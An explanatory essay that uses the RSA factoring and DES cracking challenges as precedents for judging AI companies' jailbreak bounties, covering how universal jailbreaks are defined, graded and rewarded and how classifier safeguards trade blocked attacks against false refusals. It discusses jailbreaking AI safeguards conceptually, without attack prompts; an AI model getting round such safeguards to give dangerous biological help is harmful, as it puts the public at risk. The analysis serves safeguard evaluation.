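# Cipher-Cracking Challenges and Bug Bounties as Precedents for AI Safeguard Claims

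## What a public challenge promises and what an AI safeguard claim says

A public challenge offers a reward to anyone who can defeat a stated security claim. Cryptographers have made such offers since 1977. Software vendors run bug bounties, which are related standing programs that pay outsiders who report flaws privately. Companies that build large AI models now offer money to people who can get past the models' safeguards, and they cite unclaimed prizes as evidence that the safeguards work. The strength of that evidence depends on the terms of the offer, which vary widely.

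Gardner (1977), in *A new kind of cipher that would take millions of years*, gave readers of *Scientific American* a coded message of 128 digits, with a $100 prize for recovering the original. The cipher was RSA, named after its inventors Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, raised its reward for a "universal jailbreak" of its GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models to $50,000. A universal jailbreak here is a single way of prompting a model that defeats its biological safeguards across a whole set of test questions.

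### The parts of a challenge

Every offer of this kind rests on a claim. In 1977 the claim was that nobody could read the message without knowing two secret prime numbers, of 64 and 65 digits, whose product the inventors had published. OpenAI's claim is less precise. It is roughly that an outsider cannot turn the company's models into a dependable source of dangerous biological advice.

The failure condition is the result that counts as defeating the claim. For the RSA message, it was recovering the original text. In April 2026, in an earlier round of the same program, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the full reward for a single prompt that got all five biosafety questions answered, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. The scope (the systems and kinds of flaw for which a program will pay) was also narrow, covering only GPT-5.5 as it ran in the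 desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

Rivest had estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years, yet the reward was only $100. Cook remarks on this tension in *Looking back at Martin Gardner's RSA article*. A small prize can accompany a very strong claim, so the size of a reward is a poor guide to a sponsor's confidence. It does affect how much work a stranger will do for the money.

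The challenges also differ in who may enter. Anyone with a copy of the magazine could attack the RSA message. OpenAI's entrants apply with their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also ran its 2024 offer by invitation. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 through HackerOne, a company that hosts bounty programs. These offers are public, but only selected people can try for the money, which makes them closer to bug bounties than to the 1977 contest.

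A reader could check a candidate solution to the RSA message with arithmetic, by writing it as a number, raising it to the power 9007, dividing by the published 129-digit product, and seeing whether the remainder matched the coded message. Answers from an AI model need grading, and the grader has to decide how much detail is too much. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports tests of one family of safeguards in which another AI model graded the answers. The grading model scored each answer against a list of expected points, and an answer counted as a success if it reached at least half the score of a model with no safeguards.

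The last point of comparison is what the sponsor publishes. The RSA inventors released everything a stranger needed to attempt the problem and check a solution. OpenAI calls its test a "predefined biosafety challenge," but its July announcement does not include the questions. A company would understandably hesitate to circulate the biology questions it most wants to block. Published bounty terms can still cover many topics. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' bounty and disclosure policies, sorted their contents into categories that include eligible flaws, excluded flaws and the reasons for excluding them, criteria for severity and pay, testing guides, and prohibited conduct.

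### Why the terms have to come first

Precommitment means fixing and publishing the failure condition and the reward before anyone makes an attempt. Without it, a sponsor can respond to a break by saying it doesn't count, perhaps because the attacker used an unrealistic setup or the output was harmless. Such objections may well be valid, but an outsider has no good way to tell whether they are excuses, because the sponsor set the failure condition after seeing the result.

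AI companies and their critics have already had this kind of argument. Kovacs reported in *SecurityWeek* that after a researcher shared apparent jailbreaks of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model, the company replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others offered no meaningful uplift. Uplift is what an attacker gains from a model beyond what other available tools provide, and people can disagree in good faith about how large it is.

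Fixing the terms of a challenge in advance also constrains attackers. If the published terms require five complete answers, someone who gets a model to produce one alarming paragraph cannot claim to have won.

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), follows the same principle. It recommends that, before gathering evidence, developers state what their safeguards must achieve and ideally name the attackers they have in mind and their assumptions. In practice, developers precommit to different degrees. OpenAI fixed the condition for its full reward in advance but kept smaller awards for "partial wins" at its own discretion. Anthropic announced in 2024 that a jailbreak would count as universal if it got the model to answer "a defined number of specific harmful questions". It promised participants detailed instructions but left the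 number out of the public announcement.

### Safeguards and how they fail

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Anthropic lists four layers for Fable 5: safety training, classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls. Safety training, often called refusal training, teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. A safety classifier is a smaller, separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In offline monitoring, the company later searches usage records for patterns of misuse. Access controls determine who can use a system. For example, only a small group of trusted partners received Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model but has fewer safeguards.

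Classifiers matter most for the prizes because several of the offers were designed to test them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which one classifier reads the user's request and another reads the answer while the model is still writing it. The second classifier keeps a running score of how harmful the full answer is likely to be, and the system cuts the answer off if the score passes a set threshold.

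A stricter threshold catches more attacks but causes more false refusals, in which harmless requests are blocked. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", a band of probably innocent requests that the classifiers block so that fewer dangerous ones get through. In automated tests, Sharma and colleagues found that a model guarded by classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without them, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. Both the jailbreak and ordinary refusal figures are needed because a company could make any model very hard to jailbreak by having it refuse nearly everything, and a prize that pays only for successful attacks would not reveal the false refusals.

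A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Jailbreaks vary widely in what they unlock. Anthropic separates minor ones, which reach only into the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behavior. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of blocked requests. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who tests safeguards at UK AISI, contrasts a model that once said something toxic with a "recipe" that a user can apply repeatedly to get harmful and accurate information.

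Sharma and colleagues concentrate on the recipe because they worry chiefly about people without expertise who want to carry out a complicated scientific process, such as making a chemical weapon. Such a person cannot check the model's answers, so the answers have to be reliable. The process has many steps, so the model has to help with nearly all of them. The instructions also have to be more specific than general textbook knowledge. One lucky answer would not meet any of these needs, but a universal jailbreak meets them all and in effect gives the attacker a model with no safeguards.

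Another, more practical reason is that companies do not think they can stop every jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, from June 2026, says that perfect resistance is probably out of reach for any provider at present, and that the aim is to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce. A sponsor that offered a prize for any jailbreak would therefore pay out constantly and learn little. Universal jailbreaks are rarer, but UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the institute had found one in every system it had tested.

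However, "universal" has no agreed meaning, and each program defines it for itself. The word needs a threshold even outside the prizes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which tested several companies' models against a common set of attacks, set its threshold as a success rate.

| Source | What a jailbreak had to do to count as universal |
|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model |
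| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Answer all eight test questions, each scoring at least half of what an unguarded model scores |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Answer all five test questions with one prompt, from a clean chat, without triggering moderation |
| Timm and colleagues | Succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse |

Most people would consider a jailbreak that gets a model to answer seven questions out of ten a serious finding, but it would not meet the condition in the table's first row. So a report that nobody found a universal jailbreak means little until the reader knows which definition the testers used.

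### Claims that one example can refute

A single piece of evidence could refute the RSA claim. Anyone who produced the two secret primes would have shown that outsiders could find them, and a skeptic could confirm this by multiplying them together. Such evidence is called a witness. Finding a witness may take years, but checking it is quick and does not require trusting the finder or the sponsor.

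Many claims about AI safeguards are about how often the safeguards fail. After outside researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier and announced that it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. One transcript of the technique working would not refute that claim, because even a safeguard that blocks exactly 99% of attempts will probably fail at least once against a persistent attacker. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* gets through is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. To refute the 99% figure, a critic has to count both attempts and successes. Five successes in 100 attempts would be strong evidence against it, because a safeguard that really blocked 99% would let through five or more in only about one in 300 such trials. The two sides would still have to agree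 on what counts as an attempt, and real attackers learn from each failure, so their attempts are not independent.

A single example can do even less to settle other claims, such as those made in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) argues that an AI assistant, given its safeguards, does not cause large-scale harm above some threshold "in expectation", that is, on average across the ways events might go. The developer in the example has a team of testers try to get a representative set of harmful requests answered, and records how many each tester manages in a given time. Because the argument already takes successful attacks into account, it fails only if they come too quickly and with too little effort.

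A prize for a universal jailbreak falls somewhere between these types. It replaces a claim about how well a safeguard works with the yes-or-no question of whether any single prompt can pass the whole test. A winning prompt resembles a witness because the sponsor can run it again, but it is a weaker one than a pair of primes because the model may respond differently the next time and someone still has to grade the answers.

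If nobody wins the reward, the claim remains unproven in either setting, because the next person to try might succeed. The result can still support a statement about how much effort an attack would take. Where Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak, they reported a lower bound on the cost of finding one. An attacker using their method would probably have to spend at least that much, and possibly far more.

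### Three questions for each case

The cases that follow run from cipher contests to AI bounties, and the same three questions apply to all of them.

1. What had the sponsor fixed in advance as a failure?
2. What effort did the prize measure?
3. What trust did the result earn?

Effort needs the most care because its units vary. Breaking a cipher takes mostly computing time, while breaking an AI safeguard has so far taken mostly human time, and sometimes not much of it. UK AISI needed about 10 minutes of expert work to break the safeguards on one model and over 7 hours for another released six months later. That is a large improvement, but still less than one working day. The time also depends on who does the work, and the institute expects that a novice would have taken far longer.

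Trust depends on whether people responded to the result by adopting the system, continuing to rely on it, or replacing it. Sponsors also use null results for their own purposes. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic objected, partly because no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. Government, private and in-house teams had spent thousands of hours on that testing, with no open prize.

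## The RSA Factoring Challenge

Gardner's $100 message grew into the longest-running public challenge in cryptography. In 1991 RSA Laboratories, the research arm of the company founded by RSA's inventors, published a list of numbers to factor, that is, to split into the primes that multiply to make them. The company stopped paying prizes in 2007, but people still work on the list and factored three more numbers in the autumn of 2026.

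### Why RSA depends on factoring

An RSA user has a public key, which anyone can use to encode a message, and a private key, which decodes it. In a toy version, the user multiplies the primes 89 and 97 to get 8,633 and publishes that product and an exponent, say 5, as the public key. To send the number 10, a sender raises it to the fifth power to get 100,000, divides that by 8,633, and sends the remainder, 5,037.

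Decoding uses a second exponent that undoes the first. To find it, the user subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results, which gives 88 × 96 = 8,448. The second exponent is 5,069, because multiplying it by 5 and dividing by 8,448 leaves a remainder of 1. Raising 5,037 to the power 5,069 and taking the remainder after division by 8,633 gives back 10. An eavesdropper who knows only 8,633 and 5 has no obvious way to get 8,448 without first finding 89 and 97.

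Factoring 8,633 is easy, because trying the primes in order reaches 89 on the 24th attempt. The same search would take far too long to be practical for the 617-digit numbers in common use today. Checking a proposed pair of factors is easy at any size, and for 8,633 it takes one multiplication, 89 × 97.

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, or that breaking RSA requires it, so confidence in RSA rests on the results of attempts to break it.

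### The prizes, from 1977 to 2007

Gardner's number later became known as RSA-129, after its length in digits. Rivest's estimate of 40 quadrillion years assumed the best factoring method known in 1977 and the fastest computers of the time. The inventors' 1978 paper on RSA gave much lower estimates of 74 years for a 100-digit number and 3.8 billion years for a 200-digit one, on a computer doing a million steps a second.

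Carl Pomerance devised a faster factoring method, the quadratic sieve, in 1981, and the internet later let strangers pool their computers. Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland recruited about 600 volunteers, who ran a version of the sieve on some 1,600 machines for eight months. In April 1994, after the message had gone unsolved for 17 years, the organizers announced the factors and the decoded text, "The Magic Words are Squeamish Ossifrage." They gave the $100 to the Free Software Foundation.

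The numbers on the 1991 list ranged from 100 to 500 digits in steps of ten, so each was somewhat harder to factor than the last. Lenstra factored the smallest, RSA-100, in about two weeks. Stamm-Wilbrandt later factored it in about an hour and a half on a single modern desktop processor.

In 2001 the company replaced the list with eight numbers, each with its own cash prize. It named them by their length in bits (binary digits), from RSA-576 at $10,000 to RSA-2048 at $200,000. The two naming schemes still cause confusion. *New RSA number factored* points out that RSA-768, which has 768 bits, is smaller than RSA-260, which has 260 decimal digits, or 862 bits.

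These terms were unambiguous. RSA Laboratories published the numbers and the rewards, and breaking a number meant finding its two prime factors. RSA Laboratories said it had generated the primes on a computer with no network connection and then destroyed the hard drive, so that it did not have the answers itself.

A team led by Jens Franke at the University of Bonn collected $10,000 for RSA-576 in December 2003, and Franke and three colleagues collected $20,000 for RSA-640 in November 2005. In 2007 the company closed the contest, explaining that the industry now understood the strength of common ciphers much better. Six prizes worth a total of $605,000 remained unclaimed. One was $50,000 for RSA-768, which an international team including Thorsten Kleinjung, one of the RSA-640 winners, factored in December 2009, more than two years after the contest closed. RSA-704, a smaller number that had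 carried a $30,000 prize, was not factored until 2012.

### How the challenge measured effort

Modern factoring methods look for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the target. For the toy number 8,633, such a pair is easy to find, since 93² is 8,649, which is 16, or 4², more than 8,633. So 8,633 = 93² − 4² = (93 − 4) × (93 + 4) = 89 × 97. With large numbers, people can't find a pair by luck and have to construct one. In the first stage, called sieving, computers collect an enormous number of values that factor completely into small primes. In the second, they solve a huge system of equations, called the "matrix," to find a combination of those values in which every prime appears an even number of times, so that the product is a square.

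Sieving is easy to spread over many machines that hardly communicate, which is how 600 volunteers could do it by email. The matrix stage needs closely connected computers. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, reproduces a breakdown for one record: 2,450 core-years of sieving and 250 for the matrix. (A core-year is the work one processor core does in a year.)

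The fastest known method for large numbers on ordinary computers is the general number field sieve. Leaving out a correction that shrinks as the numbers grow, its running time for a number *n* is proportional to

exp[ (64/9)^(1/3) × (ln *n*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *n*)^(2/3) ]

The work needed to factor *n* grows as *e* raised to the product of three numbers: about 1.923, the cube root of the natural logarithm of *n*, and the square of the cube root of the logarithm of that logarithm. Since the logarithm of *n* is proportional to its length, the work grows much faster than any fixed power of the length but more slowly than a true exponential. Between 800 and 900 bits, adding about 34 bits multiplies the work by roughly 2.6.

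The formula gives only ratios, so a forecast also requires a measurement of the computing work for at least one factorization. The challenge provided such measurements. The table's predicted work column applies the formula with RSA-155 set to 1.

| Number | Size | Date | Predicted work | Reported computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-155 | 512 bits | August 1999 | 1 | about 36 processor-years (sieving only) |
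| RSA-768 | 768 bits | December 2009 | 6,000 | about 2,000 core-years |
| RSA-240 | 795 bits | December 2019 | 14,000 | about 900 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | February 2020 | 37,000 | about 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | September 3, 2026 | 96,000 | about 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | September 19, 2026 | 250,000 | about 30 GPU-years |

The computing times for RSA-240 and the two 2026 records come from *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records. The 4,000 core-years sometimes quoted for RSA-240 also include a second record, a discrete logarithm, according to *RSA-240 Factored* (2019). Computing discrete logarithms is a different problem that other ciphers rely on. *Factoring RSA-240 and computing discrete logarithms in a 240-digit prime field* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2021) describes doing both with the same software and hardware.

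A core-year is also an unstable unit, because cores get faster. RSA-240 should have been a little over twice as hard as RSA-768, yet it took less than half as many core-years. Better processors and better-chosen settings together made each core-year about five times as productive in a decade. The formula did well when the hardware stayed the same. It predicts that RSA-250 would take 2.7 times as much work as RSA-240, and the actual ratio was about 3.

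The prizes did not grow in proportion to the work. RSA-640 took about 30 processor-years, so its $20,000 prize came to roughly 8 cents per processor-hour, close to what cloud companies charged a few years later. The RSA-768 prize, had it still been on offer, would have come to about a third of a cent per processor-hour. The Bonn group that won the RSA-640 prize had factored a larger number, RSA-200, six months earlier and received nothing for it. Most of the effort went unpaid, and the people involved seem to have wanted the record more than the money.

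The mismatch was greatest at the top of the list. RSA-2048 carried 20 times the prize of RSA-576, but by the formula it needs about 800 trillion times the work. Nobody could have won that $200,000 with the number field sieve. Winning it required a fundamentally faster method, so the prize could only serve to reveal that someone had found one. It was probably not very good at that, because a spy agency with such a method would have had strong reasons to keep it secret. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that the US National Security Agency (NSA) says it employs more mathematicians than anyone else in the country, and that the last American codebreaking successes on record in any detail date from World War II.

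The RSA Factoring Challenge was most informative when someone won, because each win showed how much computation it took to factor a number of that size. The years in which RSA-2048 went unclaimed added very little information.

### From records to key sizes

RSA-155 was important because it was 512 bits long, which was then a common key length, partly due to US restrictions on exporting stronger cryptography. The team that factored it did the sieving on about 300 ordinary workstations and PCs in under four months. After that, it was hard to justify using a 512-bit key to protect anything valuable.

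The RSA-768 team estimated that a 1,024-bit number, the next common key size, would be about a thousand times harder to factor than RSA-768. It thought an academic group could well factor one within a decade and advised people to stop using such keys within three or four years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) disallowed them for new signatures after 2013. The forecast was too pessimistic, since nobody has publicly factored RSA-1024 yet. The advice was still sensible, because a key has to stay secure for as long as the secrets it protects must be kept, and replacing keys across the internet takes years.

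Standards bodies also convert key lengths into "bits of security." A system with 74 bits of security takes about as much work to break as trying every possible key of a 74-bit cipher, and each additional bit doubles the work. *New RSA number factored* uses such a conversion to put an 862-bit RSA key at 74 bits, while *Is RSA broken?* puts a 2,048-bit key at about 112 bits.

### The 2026 records

RSA-250 held the record for more than six years. Then, on September 3, 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260." The next day, Gudipati (2026) recorded the larger of RSA-260's two prime factors in an online catalog of notable primes, under the title *50286...78379 (130-digits)*.

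Lu did not explain the method at first, beyond a joke about paper and pencil. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* guessed that Lu had tested randomly chosen primes until one worked. That could not have succeeded, because there are more than 10¹²⁷ primes with 130 digits. According to *Is RSA broken?*, Lu had used AI to help adapt an open-source number field sieve program to run on GPUs, the chips that AI companies use to train their models. The confusion over the method did not affect the result, which, as the magazine pointed out, anyone could confirm with a single division.

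Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on RSA-250, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computation. That would be around 8,000 core-years, so each of Lu's GPUs did the work of roughly 600 of the processor cores used for RSA-250. Lu put the market price of the computing at about $400,000.

Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored RSA-896. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, credits Claude as a partner and prints both primes, but does not give a cost. *Is RSA broken?* reports that the computation took about 30 GPU-years, on up to 2,048 GPUs over ten days. At Lu's prices, that would cost nearly $900,000, compared with the $75,000 prize offered for factoring the number until 2007. The actual cost was presumably lower, because the GPUs were otherwise idle, according to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

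In November Lu also factored RSA-270, which has 895 bits, one fewer than the record. Older numbers are also getting easier to factor. Heinrichs and Januszewski report in *cuda-mpqs* factoring RSA-155 again in July 2026, entirely on GPUs with the older quadratic sieve.

These engineering gains do not bring 2,048-bit keys within reach, because the underlying method is still the number field sieve. By the formula, RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times harder than RSA-896. Factoring it would take around a trillion GPU-years, or a million years on a million GPUs. *Is RSA broken?* rightly calls this an extrapolation, since it leaves out memory limits and the difficulty of the matrix stage, but even a thousandfold error would not matter much. RSA-1024 is far easier, at about 30 times the work of RSA-896. It would need some 900 GPU-years, which Weis's 2,048 GPUs could supply in a little over five months.

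### Forging signatures without factoring

All these estimates concern factoring, but in September 2026 researchers at the University of California San Diego showed that attacking some uses of RSA does not require factoring.

RSA can also sign messages. The owner of the private key applies the secret exponent to a number, and anyone can check the signature with the public exponent. In raw RSA, multiplying the signatures on 2 and 3 and taking the remainder gives a valid signature on 6. An attacker who can get a service to sign many chosen numbers can combine the results into a signature that the service never issued. The usual defense is padding, which puts the message into a fixed format with extra data before signing so that the products of signatures are no longer useful.

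The new attack works only on unpadded signatures and needs a signer that will answer billions of requests. OpenNET's *Метод атаки, значительно сокращающий ресурсы для подделки цифровых подписей RSA* (2026) reports that attacking a 1,024-bit key takes about 2³² (4.3 billion) signatures and then 1,380 core-years of computing, which took the researchers five months on a university cluster. Factoring the same key would take between 500,000 and a million core-years. The attack never recovers the private key, but it lets the attacker sign arbitrary data with some further work for each signature.

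The conditions rule out most ordinary uses of RSA but fit some blind signature systems, in which the signer deliberately does not see what it is signing. One such system is Privacy Pass, which lets people prove they have passed a check without revealing who they are. For its 2,048-bit keys, the attacker would need about 2⁴³ signatures, or nearly 9 trillion. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes the technique as practical only against 1,024-bit keys, which are already deprecated, though it lowers the estimated security of longer keys in some uses.

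The computation for the forgery took about half as many core-years as factoring RSA-250 had, while RSA-1024 remained unfactored. Someone who judged 1,024-bit keys only by the challenge would have missed the danger. The challenge had an exact failure condition, but it covered only factoring, which is one way of attacking RSA.

### Discoveries that outsiders cannot check

Lu posted an answer without explaining the method. Three months later, two AI companies announced that they had methods but gave no answers that anyone could check.

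In the first official statement, on December 2, 2026, US security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist future quantum computers. RSA is not post-quantum, because a large enough quantum computer could quickly factor the large numbers it relies on.

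On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement saying that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. They named no algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The statement defends the testing by arguing that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them." The RSA challenge relied on the same reasoning, but the public cannot see the attempts in this case.

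Outsiders had to rely on clues, several of which Soghoian collected the day before the joint statement. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the target might be 256-bit elliptic curves, the main alternative to RSA on today's web. Schneier had heard from a source that one such curve was "broken," a word cryptographers use more loosely than other people do. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA were affected. The arithmetic showing that the number field sieve cannot reach RSA-2048 may therefore be correct without settling whether RSA is safe.

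The companies had a decent reason for secrecy, since a published attack helps criminals as well as defenders. But others can sometimes check a claim even when the method stays secret. Anyone with a much faster way to factor could prove it by publishing the prime factors of RSA-1024. For other kinds of attack, a zero-knowledge proof can sometimes show that a claim is true without revealing why. Google used one in March 2026 to support its estimates of what a quantum attack would require while keeping the design secret, as sysdesign-wiki's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026) recounts.

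*some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, distinguishes full attacks, which the finder can demonstrate with code that recovers keys, from subtler speedups of attacks that remain impractical. Speedups are harder to demonstrate. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem means what people take it to mean.

Green belongs to a new body that might supply such experts, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which offers advice on how to disclose a break and whom to tell. Its 21 members serve in a personal capacity and include Nadia Heninger, one of the six people who factored RSA-240 and RSA-250. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported that the group launched in late November amid online rumors that AI had broken encryption.

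CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), dated November 30, reviews results that Anthropic had shared with several of the group's members two weeks earlier, including a new quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind some of NIST's post-quantum standards. The reviewers found that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of those standards, which makes it much worse than known attacks. They also expected others to improve it. They asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort each had received. Those reports would give outsiders a record of failed attacks, which the RSA challenge never collected, as well as successful ones.

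The assessment covers only those published results, which the joint statement describes as unrelated to the withheld weaknesses. The public's evidence for those weaknesses is the word of the two companies and the government agencies they briefed.

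## The DES Challenges

RSA Data Security, whose factoring prizes tested a cipher it sold, offered $10,000 in January 1997 for breaking a cipher it hoped to see replaced, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The US government had adopted DES in 1977, and banks still relied on it. Baldwin (1997), writing for the company in *RSA Announces New "DES Challenge"*, described DES keys as offering only marginal protection and predicted that volunteers on the internet could find one in a matter of weeks. The first search took until June, and by January 1999 the record for finding a key was 22 hours and 15 minutes.

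### Trying every key

DES encrypts and decrypts with the same secret 56-bit key, so there are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶. A brute-force search, which tries keys one after another, finds the right one on average after half of them, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ attempts. Two decades of research had produced no better practical attack on DES, so its strength depended on how quickly and cheaply a machine could try keys.

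To win, an entrant had to recover the key to a coded message that RSA Laboratories published. A reply to a forum question from Bastien (2018) quotes the 1997 rules, under which every secret message began with the same 24 characters, "The unknown message is:" followed by a space. DES works on blocks of eight characters, so entrants knew the contents of the first three blocks. A wrong key produces an effectively random block, which has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of matching the known one. Even a search of all 2⁵⁶ keys would turn up a false match on the first block in only about one contest in 256, and checking the second block would almost certainly rule it out. A program could therefore recognize the right key without anyone judging the result.

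### Four searches

The first winner was DESCHALL, a volunteer project started by the programmer Rocke Verser. Curtin and Dolske, who helped run it, describe the search in *A Brute Force Search of DES Keyspace* (1998). A central server handed out blocks of keys to volunteers' computers, which tested them in their idle time and reported back. Each report included figures from the search so the server could check that the computer had done the work. Computers at more than 78,000 internet addresses took part.

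A 90 MHz Pentium in Salt Lake City found the key, according to the project's data sheet, which Gering forwarded to a mailing list (*DESCHALL Press Release*, 1997). The computer tested about 250,000 keys a second, so on its own it would have needed more than 4,500 years on average to find the key. The finder received $4,000 of the prize.

A similar volunteer network, distributed.net, won the second contest. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties nonprofit, won the third with a machine it had built for the purpose. EFF and distributed.net won the fourth together, using that machine and nearly 100,000 PCs. The table's average time is how long it would take to try half the keys at the peak speed.

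| Contest | Winner | Time from launch | Keys tried | Peak keys per second | Average time at peak speed | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, January to June 1997 | DESCHALL | 140 days | 25% | 7 billion | 60 days | $10,000 |
| II-1, January to February 1998 | distributed.net | 40 days | 88% | 34 billion | 12 days | $5,000 under the rules |
| II-2, July 1998 | EFF | 56 hours | 25% | 93 billion | 4.5 days | $10,000 |
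| III, January 1999 | EFF and distributed.net | 22 hours 15 minutes | 24% | 245 billion | 41 hours | $10,000 |

Published times for the first two contests differ. EFF (1999) gives 96 days for the first, apparently counting only from mid-March, when DESCHALL's search got going. For the second, McNett (1998) announced 39 days in *The secret message is* and EFF later gave 41, but the start and finish times in McNett's statistics are a little over 40 days apart.

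The elapsed times also depended partly on luck. Three of the winners found the key after trying about a quarter of the possibilities, while distributed.net tried nearly all of them. Peak search speed rose 35-fold between the first contest and the last, which is a better measure of progress than the 150-fold drop in elapsed time.

### Paying for speed

After the first break, another search at the same speed would have taught people very little, so RSA Laboratories changed the prize. In its technical newsletter, *CryptoBytes* (1997), it promised a new message every January and July and tied the reward to the previous best time. An entrant who needed no more than 25% of that time would get $10,000. The reward fell to $5,000 for up to 50% and $1,000 for up to 75%, and anyone slower would get nothing.

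The company set the first benchmark at 90 days. distributed.net took 40 days, about 45% of the benchmark, which put it in the $5,000 band. Winning the next full prize required finding the key in about ten days. EFF's machine could try every key in about nine, so it would probably have won the $10,000 even if the right key had been the last one it tried.

For the January 1999 contest, the company switched to fixed time limits. American Banker's *Another RSA Turkey-Shoot At U.S. Encryption Standard* lists prizes of $10,000 for a solution within 24 hours, $5,000 within 48 and $1,000 within 56. The winners beat the first limit by less than two hours. They needed luck, because even at peak speed they could try only about 29% of the keys in a day. Under the earlier percentages, their time would have earned $5,000.

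In the later contests, the clock started when the message appeared, so entrants had to prepare in advance. DESCHALL, by contrast, had spent part of its 140 days writing software and recruiting. These contests therefore came closer to measuring how long a prepared attacker needs, which is what someone with secrets to protect would want to know.

### A sponsor that wanted a break

RSA Data Security had a commercial interest in the outcome. It sold encryption software, and alongside the DES contest it offered prizes for breaking its own RC5 cipher at key lengths from 40 to 128 bits. These prizes would let it show customers how much protection a longer key added. The company's bias mattered less because anyone could check the result by trying the winning key on the published message.

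A sponsor with a stake in the result could still make the contest easier than a real attack. Entrants were told how the message began, but this made the contest only slightly easier, since many real files also start with fixed text. EFF's machine could also work without a known opening, by looking for keys that decrypted the message into only letters, digits and punctuation. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) reports that the machine found the keys to test files from Microsoft Word and Excel with no information except which program had created them.

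In *Better DES challenge update*, the cryptographer Matt Blaze (1997) objected that RSA could not prove it had not leaked a hint to the winner, though he stressed that there was no reason to think it had. For the second series, RSA Laboratories had its software destroy each key after use, but outsiders still had to trust that it did.

Blaze proposed a challenge that avoided the problem. Entrants had to find a DES key that turned a block made of one repeated byte into another block made of one repeated byte. There are 256 × 256 such pairs, and each has about a 1 in 256 chance of having a key that works, so about 256 solutions should exist. Blaze did not know any of them, and would have had to search the keys or break the cipher to help an entrant cheat. The challenge was meant to show that this could be done. The prize began at $7, and pledges raised it to $498 within a week. EFF's machine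 found the first solution.

RSA wanted someone to break DES and published practice problems to help people test their software. A company defending its own product, by contrast, has little reason to make a contest easy and can be relieved when nobody claims the prize. If DES had survived despite RSA's help, that would have been fairly good evidence that ordinary volunteers could not break it, but little evidence about whether intelligence agencies could.

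### How officials used the first break

The 1997 result did not immediately persuade people that DES was weak. Gering complained within days that the press release had focused so much on the effort required that the news coverage made DES sound secure.

US officials soon made that argument themselves, while Congress was considering whether to lift the restrictions on exporting strong encryption. EFF's *Overview*, the first chapter of its book about the machine, reprints testimony that William Crowell, deputy director of the NSA, gave to a House committee nine days after DESCHALL found the key. Crowell said that it had taken 78,000 computers 96 days to read one message, and disputed that this showed DES to be weak. Crowell also said that the same effort against a 64-bit key would take 7,000 years. The correct figure is 67 years, because a 64-bit key has 256 times as many possibilities as a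 56-bit one.

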